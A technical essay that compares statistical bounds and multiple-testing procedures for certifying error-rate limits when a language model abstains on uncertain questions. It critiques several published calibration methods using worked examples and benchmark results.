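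The Chernoff and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds both stop at 600. For the 650 threshold, the Chernoff p-value is 12.6% and the Bentkus p-value is 2.718 × 2.6%, or 7.0%, so both are above the 5% limit. Without the constant 2.718, the Bentkus p-value would be 2.6% and the deployer could use the 650 threshold.

Betting gives a similar answer. Against a candidate rate of 10%, a fixed stake of 0.25 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.025 for each correct answer and by 0.775 for each error. At the threshold with 600 answers, 560 correct answers and 40 errors turn one unit into about 38, above the 20 needed to reject the 10% rate. At the threshold with 650 answers, 600 correct answers and 50 errors turn it into only 7.9. No other fixed stake would end noticeably higher on those 650 answers, because the best final wealth for a fixed stake is one divided by the Chernoff p-value. Varying the stakes or a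 lucky order of questions could still push the wealth past 20 at some point. The result can therefore depend on the order of the questions, unlike a binomial count.

The choice of bound greatly affects how many correct answers the system releases. Of the model's 800 correct answers, the system releases 386 at the threshold that passes Hoeffding, 560 at the loosest threshold that passes Chernoff and 600 at the loosest that passes Clopper–Pearson.

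### Which part of the margin is avoidable

At the 650 threshold, the Hoeffding bound is 4.8 points above the observed error rate, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1.9 points above it. The 2.9-point difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality is looser, so using Clopper–Pearson on the same data removes it.

The other 1.9 points are almost entirely sampling uncertainty. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, derives the average distance between the Clopper–Pearson bound and the true rate. The leading term is

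z · √( e(1 − e) / m )

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. This is the usual standard error scaled to the chosen confidence, and the remaining terms shrink at least as fast as 1/m. With 650 answers and an error rate of 7.7%, the leading term is 1.7 points.

A better inequality can't remove this part. If the true error rate is 10% or slightly higher, a valid rule may pass the threshold in at most 5% of calibration sets. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the best such rule passes the sets with the fewest errors. With 650 released answers and a true rate of 10%, the chance of 52 or fewer errors is 4.8%, and the chance of 53 or fewer is 6.3%. A rule that always passes sets with 53 or fewer errors therefore breaks the guarantee.

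At this sample size, the exact test certifies a 10% target only if the observed error rate is 8.0% or lower. Hoeffding's inequality requires 33 errors or fewer, which is 5.1%. If the threshold's true error rate is 8%, which meets the target, the exact test would pass it in about 54% of calibration sets and Hoeffding's inequality in about 0.2%.

Even the best test thus rejects this safe threshold almost half the time. To do better, the deployer needs more labels, a larger δ or a different guarantee. More labels help slowly, since halving the leading term takes four times as many released answers. As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk, such as a bound of 11% for a true risk of 10%. In their simulations, this took about 1,000 points for a risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.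 For selective error, only released answers count as points, so at 20% retention, getting 1,000 of them requires 5,000 labelled questions.

In their paper on LEC, Wang and colleagues attribute the conservatism of confidence-bound methods to their control of worst-case tails. This explains the gap that remains after an exact calculation, which a deployer can close only by giving up the high-probability guarantee. Hoeffding adds a further gap that tail control does not explain, and a deployer can close it without giving up anything by using the exact calculation instead.

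One published comparison seems to contradict this ranking. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested both bounds on answers from language models. It found that Clopper–Pearson gave error rates closer to the target, as expected, but that Hoeffding generally had higher power on one benchmark. Hoeffding should not have higher power on the same calibration data, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is never above the Hoeffding bound, so any threshold that passes Hoeffding also passes Clopper–Pearson. The likely cause is the paper's measure of power, which scores a run as zero whenever its error rate on the test set exceeds the target. A method whose error rate is close to the target will exceed it more often on a finite test set, even when its true error rate is acceptable.

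### What remains because errors are whole numbers

Clopper–Pearson is itself conservative because the number of errors is a whole number, so the test can rarely use the full 5% allowance. With 650 released answers, it uses 4.8%. With 200, it uses only 3.2%, which is the probability of 12 or fewer errors at a true rate of 10%. The test accepts no more than 12 because accepting 13 would raise that probability to 5.7%.

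A randomised rule could use up the rest of the 5% allowance. With 650 released answers, it would accept the threshold if there were 52 errors or fewer, as before, and about one time in seven if there were exactly 53, for a failure probability of exactly 5%. The gain is tiny, and few deployers would want an extra random draw to decide whether a threshold is deployed.

Other bounds, such as the Jeffreys bound (a Bayesian calculation with a weak prior), drop the requirement that the failure probability stay below δ for every possible error rate. Thulin shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is on average about 1/(2m) further from the true rate than the Jeffreys bound, or half an error in m released answers. That is 0.08 percentage points for 650 released answers and 0.25 for 200.

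Statisticians disagree about whether to accept this drawback. Those who favour approximate methods argue that a confidence level should hold on average over possible error rates, since the worst case may occur at a rate of no practical interest. For certifying a threshold, though, the rate that matters is the target itself. With 200 released answers and a 10% target, the Jeffreys bound would accept 13 errors, and so would fail 5.7% of the time if the true error rate were 10%.

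The approximation can be much worse near 0% or 100%, and a deployer with a 1% error target is working near 0%. Thulin reports that with 250 observations, a two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval covers the true value only about 88% of the time at some rates between 1% and 99%. Bates and colleagues similarly found that bounds based on the normal approximation were too low too often when the true mean was small. Thulin also finds that approximate intervals widened enough to be valid at every true rate generally perform worse than Clopper–Pearson.

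### Testing released answers or all questions

Every bound so far has used only the released answers. We can instead average the linear loss over all n calibration questions. Its true mean is still r(e − α), where r is retention, and the threshold is safe exactly when that mean is at most 0. This fixes the sample size at n and avoids a ratio with a random denominator. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* notes that the loss is also bounded. Its values run from −α to 1 − α, a range of width 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with the same margin formula.

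However, this version needs far more data with Hoeffding's inequality. Let g = α − e be the gap between the target α and the true error rate e, and suppose the observed rates equal the true ones.

- On released answers, m is about rn. The margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2rn)) must be at most g, so n must be at least ln(1/δ) / (2rg²).
- On all questions, the mean loss is −rg. The margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) must be at most rg, so n must be at least ln(1/δ) / (2r²g²).

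The second number is 1/r times the first. With 20% retention, a true error rate of 5% and a target of 10%, the first is 2.996/0.001, or about 3,000 questions, and the second is 2.996/0.0002, or about 15,000. At these sizes each test passes only about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall above its expected value as below it.

The extra factor arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss. At 20% retention, four questions in five are abstentions, which contribute 0, yet the margin is wide enough for each of them to vary as much as a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the nine-threshold example, the margin for 1,000 questions is 0.0387. The 400 threshold has the lowest mean loss, (14 − 40)/1,000 = −0.026, so no threshold passes.

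A bound that measures the variance avoids most of this penalty. One such bound is the empirical Bernstein bound, which in the form given by Bates and colleagues adds to the observed mean a margin of

σ̂ · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the losses in the sample. In the same 20% example, σ̂ is about 0.1, and about 2,100 questions are enough.

Betting avoids the penalty completely. When the gambler bets that the mean linear loss is below 0, an abstention leaves the wealth unchanged. A released error multiplies it by 1 − ν(1 − α) and a released correct answer by 1 + να, as in the game played on released answers alone. The two tests therefore always agree if the stakes on those answers are the same.

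| Test | Questions needed at 20% retention | Of which released |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, linear loss on all questions | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Hoeffding, released answers | 3,000 | 600 |
| Empirical Bernstein, linear loss on all questions | 2,100 | 420 |
| Chernoff, released answers | 900 | 180 |
| Betting with the best fixed stake, either way | 900 | 180 |
| Exact binomial, released answers | 600 | 120 |

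All six rows use the same true error rate, target and failure probability, and assume that the observed rates equal the true ones. The exact test needs only 120 released answers because, if the true error rate were 10%, six or fewer errors among them would occur only 3.8% of the time. For 0/1 errors and a single threshold, a deployer who switches from Hoeffding on the linear loss to the exact test on released answers needs about one twenty-fifth as many labels for the same guarantee.

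## Searching many thresholds without losing the guarantee

A confidence bound is valid at one threshold fixed in advance. A rule that deploys the loosest threshold whose bound passes will deploy an unsafe one whenever any unsafe threshold passes by chance, which can happen in more than a share δ of calibration sets.

Testing even two candidate thresholds can raise the chance of accepting an unsafe one above δ. Suppose a model's uncertainty scores are noise and its true error rate is just above 10% at every threshold, so no threshold is safe. At δ = 5%, a threshold that releases 200 answers passes the exact binomial test in 3.2% of calibration sets, and one that releases 1,000 passes in 4.9%. Both pass in some sets, and at least one passes in about 7%. With four candidates that release 29, 100, 300 and 1,000 answers, at least one passes in more than 10% of sets.

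### Learn then test

Angelopoulos and colleagues treat choosing a threshold as testing many hypotheses at once, a problem for which statisticians already had methods. Their procedure, learn then test, has four steps.

1. The deployer lists the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration data.
2. Each candidate gets a p-value for the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, as in the test of a single threshold.
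3. A multiple-testing procedure turns the p-values into a set of certified thresholds. It must control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of certifying even one unsafe threshold, at δ.
4. The deployer picks any threshold from the certified set.

The deployer can choose any threshold from the certified set without losing the guarantee, even if the choice uses the same calibration data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the set is safe, so the chosen one is too. The deployer can take the loosest one or compare several by some other measure. If the set is empty, the procedure returns no threshold.

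The simplest multiple-testing procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a threshold if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of candidates. Each unsafe threshold passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any passes is at most δ. This holds regardless of how the tests depend on one another or how the error rate varies with the threshold.

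In the nine-threshold example, the limit is 5%/9, or 0.56%. The 600 threshold passes with an exact p-value of 0.3%, but the 650 threshold fails with 2.6%. The correction therefore causes 40 more of the model's 800 correct answers to be rejected.

The Bonferroni correction gets stricter as the number of candidates grows. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is 0.005%, and the loosest of the nine thresholds to pass is 500. The correction is stricter than necessary here because it allows for the worst case, in which no two unsafe thresholds ever pass by chance on the same calibration set, while real thresholds overlap heavily.

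Another option is a bound that holds at every threshold simultaneously. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived one and found it more conservative than multiple testing. They expected this, because covering every threshold is harder than certifying a few good ones.

### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The deployer chooses an order in advance, usually from strict to loose, and tests each threshold at the full δ. The procedure stops at the first failure and certifies every threshold before it.

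The guarantee holds because the procedure can't certify any unsafe threshold without certifying the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. The true error rates and the chosen order determine which threshold that is, so it does not depend on the calibration sample.

The guarantee holds even if the error rate does not rise as the threshold loosens. Testing thresholds in a bad order can lead the system to reject more correct answers, but it does not break the guarantee. If the error rate is high among the most confident answers and lower among the rest, testing may stop before it reaches looser thresholds with acceptable error rates.

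With the exact test, the sequence passes 200, 400, 500, 600 and 650, then stops at 700. It certifies the 650 threshold, which keeps 600 correct answers. The exact test would have certified the same threshold if the deployer had named only that one in advance, so the search loses no correct answers in this example.

The deployer could even test at every calibration score, because the released group stays the same between one score and the next. A finer grid doesn't require a stricter level, but it adds points where the sequence can stop early.

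The starting point matters more. Hoeffding's p-values are 7.7% at the 200 threshold, 3.4% at 400 and 8.2% at 500. A sequence starting at 200 stops immediately and certifies nothing, while one starting at 400 certifies 400. The deployer has to choose the starting point before seeing these p-values. Someone who sees the 200 threshold fail and then restarts at 400 has made a second attempt that the 5% does not cover.

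A sensible starting threshold releases enough answers to have a real chance of passing. In their selective classification experiment on the image benchmark ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped thresholds that released fewer than 25 answers. With their 15% error target and δ = 10%, a group of 25 passes only if it contains at most one error. A deployer can use separate unlabelled questions to estimate how many answers each threshold will release, since this requires only the scores.

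### Several starting points

When the deployer doesn't know where the safe thresholds lie, testing can start at several thresholds. With s starting points, each run tests at level δ/s and continues until its first failure. The procedure certifies every threshold that passed in any run. Failures at the high-confidence end then don't stop the whole search, but each test is harder to pass because δ is divided among the runs.

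Sequential graphical testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues take from earlier work in statistics, is more flexible. The deployer gives each threshold a share of δ and draws arrows between thresholds. When a threshold passes, its share moves along its arrows and makes the thresholds they lead to easier to pass. Fixed sequence testing is the special case in which the first threshold holds all of δ and each arrow leads to the next threshold.

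One version, the fallback procedure, divides δ equally among the thresholds in the chain. In the nine-threshold example, each starts with 0.56%. The 200, 400, 500 and 600 thresholds all pass the exact test, so their shares carry forward and the 650 threshold is tested at five shares, or 2.78%. It passes because its p-value is 2.58%. If the 200 threshold had failed, the 400 threshold would still have been tested at its own 0.56%, whereas a fixed sequence starting at 200 would have stopped there.

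The table gives the loosest threshold that each procedure certifies, with the number of correct answers it releases.

| Procedure | Exact binomial test | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni over nine thresholds | 600 (560 correct) | none |
| Fixed sequence from 200 | 650 (600 correct) | none |
| Fixed sequence from 400 | 650 (600 correct) | 400 (386 correct) |
| Two starts, at 200 and 400 | 600 (560 correct) | none |
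| Fallback procedure | 650 (600 correct) | none |

With two starts, each run tests at 2.5%, which the 650 threshold narrowly misses.

If the candidate settings have no natural order, Angelopoulos and colleagues use part of the labelled data to find a promising one, then test the settings in that order on the rest. They designed this for systems with several parameters to tune, such as an object detector with three. For a single abstention threshold, testing from strict to loose is usually good enough, and splitting the data would leave fewer labels for the tests.

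### Why a monotone loss needs no correction

The earlier method of Bates and colleagues, risk-controlling prediction sets, searches a range of settings at the full δ. The model outputs a set of labels, such as possible diagnoses, instead of one answer. Enlarging the set never raises the loss, for instance the chance of leaving out the true diagnosis, so the method starts from the largest sets and shrinks them as long as the upper bound stays below α.

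This is effectively a fixed sequence, and the same proof applies. The monotone loss simplifies the search. Because each example's loss moves in one direction as the setting changes, so does the observed average, and so do the usual bounds when the sample size is fixed. The bound therefore crosses α only once, so the last setting before the first failure is also the most extreme setting that passes.

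With a 10% target for the answered-and-wrong rate, the exact p-value is 0.2% at the 740 threshold and about 22% at 800. A deployer can use the 740 threshold with no correction, but the resulting limit applies to a different error rate.

The bound on the selective error rate can cross α more than once, as Hoeffding's bound does on either side of the 400 threshold. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes can therefore give a different result from stopping at the first failure, so the two rules need different proofs.

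### Binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv search with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). It sorts the calibration answers by confidence and tests a threshold halfway down the list. SGR then moves halfway through the remaining range, to a looser threshold if the exact bound is below the target and to a stricter one otherwise. The number of steps is the base-2 logarithm of the calibration set size, rounded up, and each step uses an equal share of δ.

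For 1,000 questions, that means ten steps at 0.5% each. In the example, SGR would first test the threshold that releases 500 answers, which passes, and then the one that releases 750, which fails. At 0.5%, releasing 600 answers passes and releasing 650 fails, so the search would narrow to a threshold between them. SGR returns the last threshold it tested, along with its bound. The user has to check that bound, because with a poor score it can be far from the target.

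The proof sketch has a gap. It adds up the failure probabilities of the steps as if each step tested a threshold fixed in advance, but only the first step does. The second step tests one of two thresholds, depending on the first result, and the third tests one of four. After ten steps, the search could end at almost any of the 1,000 thresholds.

Most of this gap closes if the true error rate is monotone, meaning that it never falls as the threshold loosens. A search that knew the true error rates would make every decision correctly and visit a fixed list of ten thresholds. The real search leaves that list only when a test wrongly passes or fails a threshold. If a safe threshold fails, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all safe too when the error rate is monotone. So SGR can certify an unsafe threshold only if an unsafe threshold on the fixed list passes, and the probabilities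 of that across the ten thresholds add up to at most δ. Without monotonicity, a threshold stricter than a safe one may be unsafe, and the argument fails. Even with monotonicity, the argument does not prove the theorem's wider claim that all ten computed bounds are valid together.

The published bounds also look too low for the stated settings. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, SGR used about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1%. At the chosen threshold, it released predictions for 78.2% of them with an observed error rate of 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,911 images. If the true error rate were 1%, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 11% of the time, so these data can't certify 1% at 99.9% confidence. At the confidence level SGR assigns to each step, the exact bound is about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The error rate on the test images was still below the target.

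### COIN and CIC

Two recent methods for language models, COIN (Wang and colleagues, AAAI proceedings, March 2026) and CIC (Dong and Shinnou), use the full δ at every threshold. Both compute a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound at each threshold and look for the loosest threshold that passes.

The COIN paper describes two different rules for choosing the threshold. Its formula requires the bound to be at most α at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, which makes it a fixed sequence test. But in their practical calibration instructions, Wang and colleagues take the largest threshold whose own bound is at most α, regardless of the bounds at stricter thresholds.

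Applied literally, the formula would never release any answers at ordinary error targets. The strictest threshold releases a single answer, and even if that answer is correct, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 95%. COIN releases answers in the experiments, so the code must either start the sequence later or use the second rule.

The paper argues that a correction such as Bonferroni is unnecessary because the error rate typically rises as the threshold loosens. That reason doesn't justify skipping the correction under either rule. A search that has a fixed start and stops at the first failure is valid whether or not the error rate rises. A monotone error rate is not enough if the search takes the loosest passing threshold. In the noise example above, the true error rate never falls as the threshold loosens, yet the chance that at least one unsafe threshold passes is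 above 5%.

The proofs in the appendix to Wang and colleagues' preprint show that, for a threshold fixed in advance, the errors among released answers are binomial and each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper then applies the bound to the threshold chosen from the data, a step the proofs do not justify.

Dong and Shinnou prove a result for a threshold chosen by search. They fix a grid of K thresholds beforehand, compute each threshold's bound at δ/K, and take the loosest threshold whose bound passes. This is a Bonferroni correction, and it needs no assumption about how the error rate changes with the threshold.

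Dong and Shinnou's algorithm instead goes through every observed calibration score, computes the bound at the uncorrected δ and records the threshold each time the bound passes. It continues past failures and returns the loosest threshold that passes. A fixed sequence test would stop at the first failure, so this is not one, although Dong and Shinnou describe it that way and justify it by a near-monotonic error rate. The theorem does not cover the algorithm either.

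The algorithm regains its guarantee at the full δ if the deployer fixes a starting threshold in advance and ends the loop at the first failure. These changes don't affect the result in the nine-threshold example with the exact test, because 650 is the loosest passing threshold and every stricter one passes too. With Hoeffding, the original algorithm would deploy the 400 threshold, but the changed version would do so only if the deployer had chosen to start there.

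How often the unrepaired rule deploys an unsafe threshold depends on the score. If the score ranks answers well, the error rate climbs quickly once it exceeds the target, so only a few unsafe thresholds have any real chance of passing, and the excess over δ should be small. The excess should be larger if the error rate stays flat and close to the target, because many thresholds are then slightly unsafe.

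The experiments on COIN and CIC can't show which case applies. Both papers report the mean and standard deviation of the test error over 100 random splits, and the mean is usually below the target. But a high-probability guarantee limits how often individual runs exceed the target, which can't be determined from the mean.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* states its rule correctly. The rule starts at a high confidence cut-off, such as 0.999, lowers it step by step and stops when the exact bound rises above the target. The published proof has the same gap as COIN's, since it establishes the bound for a fixed threshold and then applies it to the one the rule selects. The conclusion still holds here because the rule is a fixed sequence test, and the standard argument for such tests fills the gap.

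The paper also tested its method on 1,000 random splits of a data set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with human raters and δ = 10%. The method met the target in 90.8% of splits. Thresholds set with no confidence bound, where the observed error rate was just low enough to meet the target, met it in 47.5% to 79.0% of splits, depending on the judge model. Agreement was measured on a finite test set, so these figures only approximate how often the true rate met the target.

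That experiment used three judge models, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and sent a question to the next judge when the current one was not confident enough. Each judge's threshold was calibrated separately, using a third of δ. With these settings, no threshold can pass for a judge with fewer than 33 answers, even if all of them agree with the human raters.

*Trust or Escalate* leaves another dependence unaddressed when it extends the method to several judges. It calibrates the second judge on the questions that the first one declined, and its proof treats them as a fresh sample. But the human labels were used to set the first judge's threshold, so they also affected which questions reached the second judge. Using separate calibration questions for each judge would remove this dependence but require more labels.

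## Measuring how many correct answers the margin costs

In the nine-threshold example, every rule with a high-probability guarantee stops before reaching the 740 threshold. If the observed rates were the true ones, the answers rejected as a result would be excess abstention. Excess abstention has five possible sources.

| Source | Why it withholds answers | Change that measures it |
|---|---|---|
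| Loose inequality | The margin is wider than the data require | Switch to the exact binomial bound at the same δ |
| Confidence margin | The observed error rate must be clearly below α | Raise δ from 5% to 50% in the exact test |
| Multiplicity correction | Each threshold faces a stricter level than δ | Drop the correction, for the measurement only |
| Coarse grid | The candidates skip the loosest threshold that would pass | Test at every calibration score |
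| Data splitting | Some labels go to another purpose, such as choosing candidates | Give the test all the labels |

Only the confidence margin comes with the high-probability guarantee itself. A better procedure can shrink the other four without weakening the guarantee.

### Changing one part at a time

To measure one source, the deployer repeatedly splits a labelled pool at random into calibration and test questions, runs two versions of a rule that differ in one part, and compares their average power on the test questions. The table shows this comparison, worked by hand, for the nine thresholds.

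| Rule | Loosest threshold certified | Correct answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 10%, no margin | 740 | 667 |
| Exact test, fixed sequence | 650 | 600 |
| Exact test, fixed sequence, half the labels | 600 | 560 |
| Exact test, Bonferroni over nine | 600 | 560 |
| Hoeffding, fixed sequence from 400 | 400 | 386 |
| Hoeffding, Bonferroni over nine | none | 0 |

The confidence margin rejects 67 correct answers, and a Bonferroni correction rejects another 40. Losing half the labels would also lead to another 40 being rejected if the smaller set shows the same error rates, because the exact p-value is then about 3% at the 600 threshold and 9.5% at 650. Testing at every score instead of on the coarse grid would release only about a dozen more correct answers, if the errors between the 650 and 700 thresholds are evenly spaced.

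Using Hoeffding's inequality loses 214 correct answers with a fixed sequence and 560 with Bonferroni, so a breakdown of the losses has to state the order in which the changes are made. A sensible order is to start with the rule in use, make every change that leaves the guarantee intact, and relax δ last.

Some changes also alter more than one thing. Adding candidates to a Bonferroni procedure makes the grid finer but the correction stricter. In their paper on stability-compensated calibration, Wang and colleagues tried their method with one candidate threshold instead of 20. They caution that this version also chose its candidate differently and used extra labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing fewer candidates.

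In a cleaner comparison, they replaced the Chernoff-type bounds in their method with Hoeffding's at a 20% target. For Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, retention on the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA fell from 77.5% to 76.2%. For Qwen3-32B, retention on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 3.2%.

### From an error margin to lost answers

A simple formula explains much of this difference. Let r be retention, e the selective error rate at the current threshold, and b the borderline error rate, which is the error rate among answers exactly at the threshold. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is then r × e.

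Suppose a safety margin forces the selective error rate down by g. The system tightens the threshold and withholds a further share x of the questions, which removes bx errors. The new selective error rate is

(re − bx) / (r − x) = e − g

and solving for x gives

x = rg / (b − e + g)

For a small margin, this is approximately rg / (b − e).

With 700 released calibration answers and a selective error rate of 10%, the exact test requires a margin of about 2 points. If retention is 70% and 35% of the borderline answers are wrong, the approximate formula gives a loss of 0.7 × 0.02 / 0.25, or 5.6 points of retention. If only 15% are wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.02 / 0.05, or 28 points.

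Withholding an answer lowers the error rate only to the extent that the answer is more likely than average to be wrong. When borderline answers are nearly as accurate as the rest, the system has to withhold many of them to gain 2 points, and most of those are correct. With an overall accuracy of 80%, the first loss is 4.6 points of power and the second is about 30.

The approximation is rough for a loss as large as 28 points. If b stayed at 15%, the full formula would give 20 points, because the remaining answers become more accurate as the threshold tightens. But b usually falls, since the answers near a stricter threshold are more confident, and this makes the loss larger. The full formula is exact if b is the average error rate of all the additional answers withheld. Moving from the threshold that keeps 740 answers to the one that keeps 650 withholds 90 more, 23 of them wrong, so b is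 25.6%. The error rate falls by 2.2 points, and the formula correctly gives a 9-point loss of retention.

A deployer can estimate b from the calibration answers on either side of the threshold, but the estimate is noisy. Between the 700 and 740 thresholds, 10 of 40 answers are wrong, so the estimate of b is 25%, with a standard error of about 7 points. That uncertainty matters most when b is close to e, because the denominator is then small.

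### Score quality near the threshold

The usual measure of an uncertainty score's quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It averages over all answers, so it may not reflect how the score performs at the threshold.

Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.846 for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA and 0.842 on TriviaQA. At a 10% target, they compared a learn-then-test rule with LEC, which aims at the average error rate and adds almost no margin.

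| Qwen2.5-32B, 10% target | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retention and error, learn then test | 79.3%, 8.1% | 29.2%, 7.6% |
| Retention and error, LEC | 84.6%, 9.9% | 38.7%, 10.2% |
| Share of LEC's retention lost | 6% | 25% |
| Error rate of the answers lost | 37% | 18% |

The last two rows follow from the reported averages. The extra answers on TriviaQA are wrong half as often as those on CommonsenseQA, so the margin removes four times as large a share of the answers on TriviaQA. Part of the difference arises because the system releases fewer TriviaQA answers, which leaves fewer to test and makes the margin larger. Any runs in which no threshold passed would also lower the 18% somewhat.

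With a weaker model, the same problem can remove nearly every answer. Qwen2.5-7B answers 45% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. At a 10% target and with the same number of labels, LEC released answers to 17.9% of the questions, while learn then test released answers to 0.5%.

### Confidence bounds against LEC on eight models

*A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) compares LEC with Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds at δ = 5%. The results are averages over 500 random splits of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with half used for calibration. The table gives the power of each rule, with a dash where the rule found no usable threshold.

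| Model | Hoeffding, 5% target | Clopper–Pearson, 5% | LEC, 5% | Hoeffding, 10% target | Clopper–Pearson, 10% | LEC, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 95.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 90.4% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 60.9% | 66.8% | 72.3% | 88.8% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 62.4% | 71.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
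| Vicuna-13B | 52.4% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 83.6% | 89.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 39.1% | 48.9% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 23.8% | 27.1% | 38.8% | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | – | – | – | 42.3% | 56.9% | 65.1% |

The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about whether Hoeffding found a feasible threshold for Qwen2.5-3B. The text reports that it found none, and compares error rates of 9.9% for LEC and 8.8% for Clopper–Pearson. Those error rates are for the 10% target, where the table lists a power of 38.8% for Hoeffding. In the table, Hoeffding fails for this model only at the 5% target.

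At the 10% target, LEC's power is on average 10.4 points higher than Hoeffding's. Switching from Hoeffding to Clopper–Pearson gains 6.7 of those points and keeps the high-probability guarantee, so nearly two-thirds of LEC's advantage comes from comparing it with a weak baseline. Hoeffding is weakest at the 5% target, where it cannot certify a threshold with fewer than 600 released calibration answers, even if all of them are correct.

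The other 3.7 points come from a weaker guarantee. LEC accepts a threshold that releases m answers if at most αm − 1 of them are wrong. When αm is a whole number, the exact binomial test at δ = 50% imposes the same condition; otherwise the two limits differ by at most one error. For example, the threshold that releases 740 answers has 73 errors, the most LEC allows, and its exact p-value is 48%. Both methods also search every calibration score for the loosest threshold that passes, so raising δ from 5% to 50% in the Clopper–Pearson baseline would give almost the same thresholds as LEC.

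That is a real gain if the deployer needs only a good average over many recalibrations, but not if they need confidence in one particular threshold.

LEC uses the same score as the baselines, so changing the threshold moves it along the same curve of retention against error but cannot improve that trade-off. For Qwen2.5-3B at the 10% target, the reported power and error rates imply that about 17% of the extra answers LEC releases are wrong.

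The formula also explains the large gap for Qwen2.5-14B at the 5% target. This model answers more than 90% of the questions correctly, so Clopper–Pearson releases roughly 2,400 calibration answers and needs a margin of only about 0.7 points. That margin still lowers power by 9.5 points, because the extra answers are wrong only about 9% of the time.

In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues call LEC's improvement in retention substantial. At the 5% target, LEC's power is on average 6.0 points higher than Clopper–Pearson's over the seven models with a usable threshold. The average gain is 3.7 points at 10%, 1.4 points at 15% and zero at 20%, because every model can then answer every question. On CommonsenseQA at the 10% target, LEC raises power from 13.7% to 27.9% for Vicuna-13B, but by only 1.6 points for OpenChat-3.5.

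Like COIN, the Clopper–Pearson baseline does not correct for the search. A version with a proven guarantee could release fewer answers, which would widen the gap with LEC.

Research in this area often compares methods with different guarantees. Wang and colleagues had earlier shown that COIN, which uses the same bounds, retains more correct answers than conformal alignment, whose guarantee concerns the average error fraction in a batch. LEC then improved on COIN's bounds by changing the guarantee again.

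Methods with similar retention can still differ in cost. Wang and colleagues tested a two-model system in which Qwen2.5-7B passes uncertain CommonsenseQA questions to the larger, more expensive LLaMA-3.1-70B. At a 5% target, the LEC version released 2,700 correct answers on average and the Clopper–Pearson version 2,703. The Clopper–Pearson version answered 17.1% of all questions with the larger model, compared with 13.3% for LEC. The Hoeffding version released only 2,016 correct answers and answered 18.4% of all questions with the larger model. For systems like this one, a comparison should report the cost per correct answer as well as the number released.

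### Learn then test against LEC

The stability-compensated calibration paper uses a learn-then-test baseline that takes 20 candidate thresholds from separate data and applies the exact binomial test to each. It makes a valid correction for searching over them, using Bonferroni at δ = 5%. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA with a 10% target, Wang and colleagues report these averages over 100 random splits.

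| Rule | Labels used to set the threshold | Retention | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn then test | 2,738 | 64.7% | 7.3% |
| Learn then test, pooled labels | 6,572 | 67.0% | 8.0% |
| LEC | 2,738 | 73.6% | 10.0% |

With equal labels, LEC releases answers to an additional 8.9% of the questions. About 2.6 points of this increase are wrong answers and 6.2 are correct, so on average 30% of these borderline answers are wrong. Given the model's accuracy of about 80%, power rises from roughly 75% to 82%.

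The margin-to-retention formula gives a rough breakdown of the 8.9 points, on the assumption that the borderline error rate stays at 30%:

- An exact test at δ = 5%, with about 1,900 released answers, requires an observed error rate of about 8.8%. The 1.2-point margin costs about 4 points of retention.
- Bonferroni lowers the level for each candidate to 0.25%, and the required error rate falls to about 8.0%. This costs another 2.5 points or so.
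- A little over 2 points remain. The coarse grid can account for them, because 20 evenly spaced candidates are 5 points of retention apart, and stopping half a step short on average costs 2.5 points.

A little under half of the gap comes from the weaker guarantee. The rest comes from a correction and a grid that lose more correct answers than the stronger guarantee requires, since testing a fine grid in a fixed sequence avoids most of both losses.

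The pooled version shows how much splitting the data reduces retention. Moving 3,834 labels to another purpose would lower retention by 2.2 points in this case. The loss is larger where labels are scarce. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the same model at a 5% target answered 66.9% of the questions with 644 calibration labels and 74.4% with 1,546.

### A-CRC-QA's reported gains

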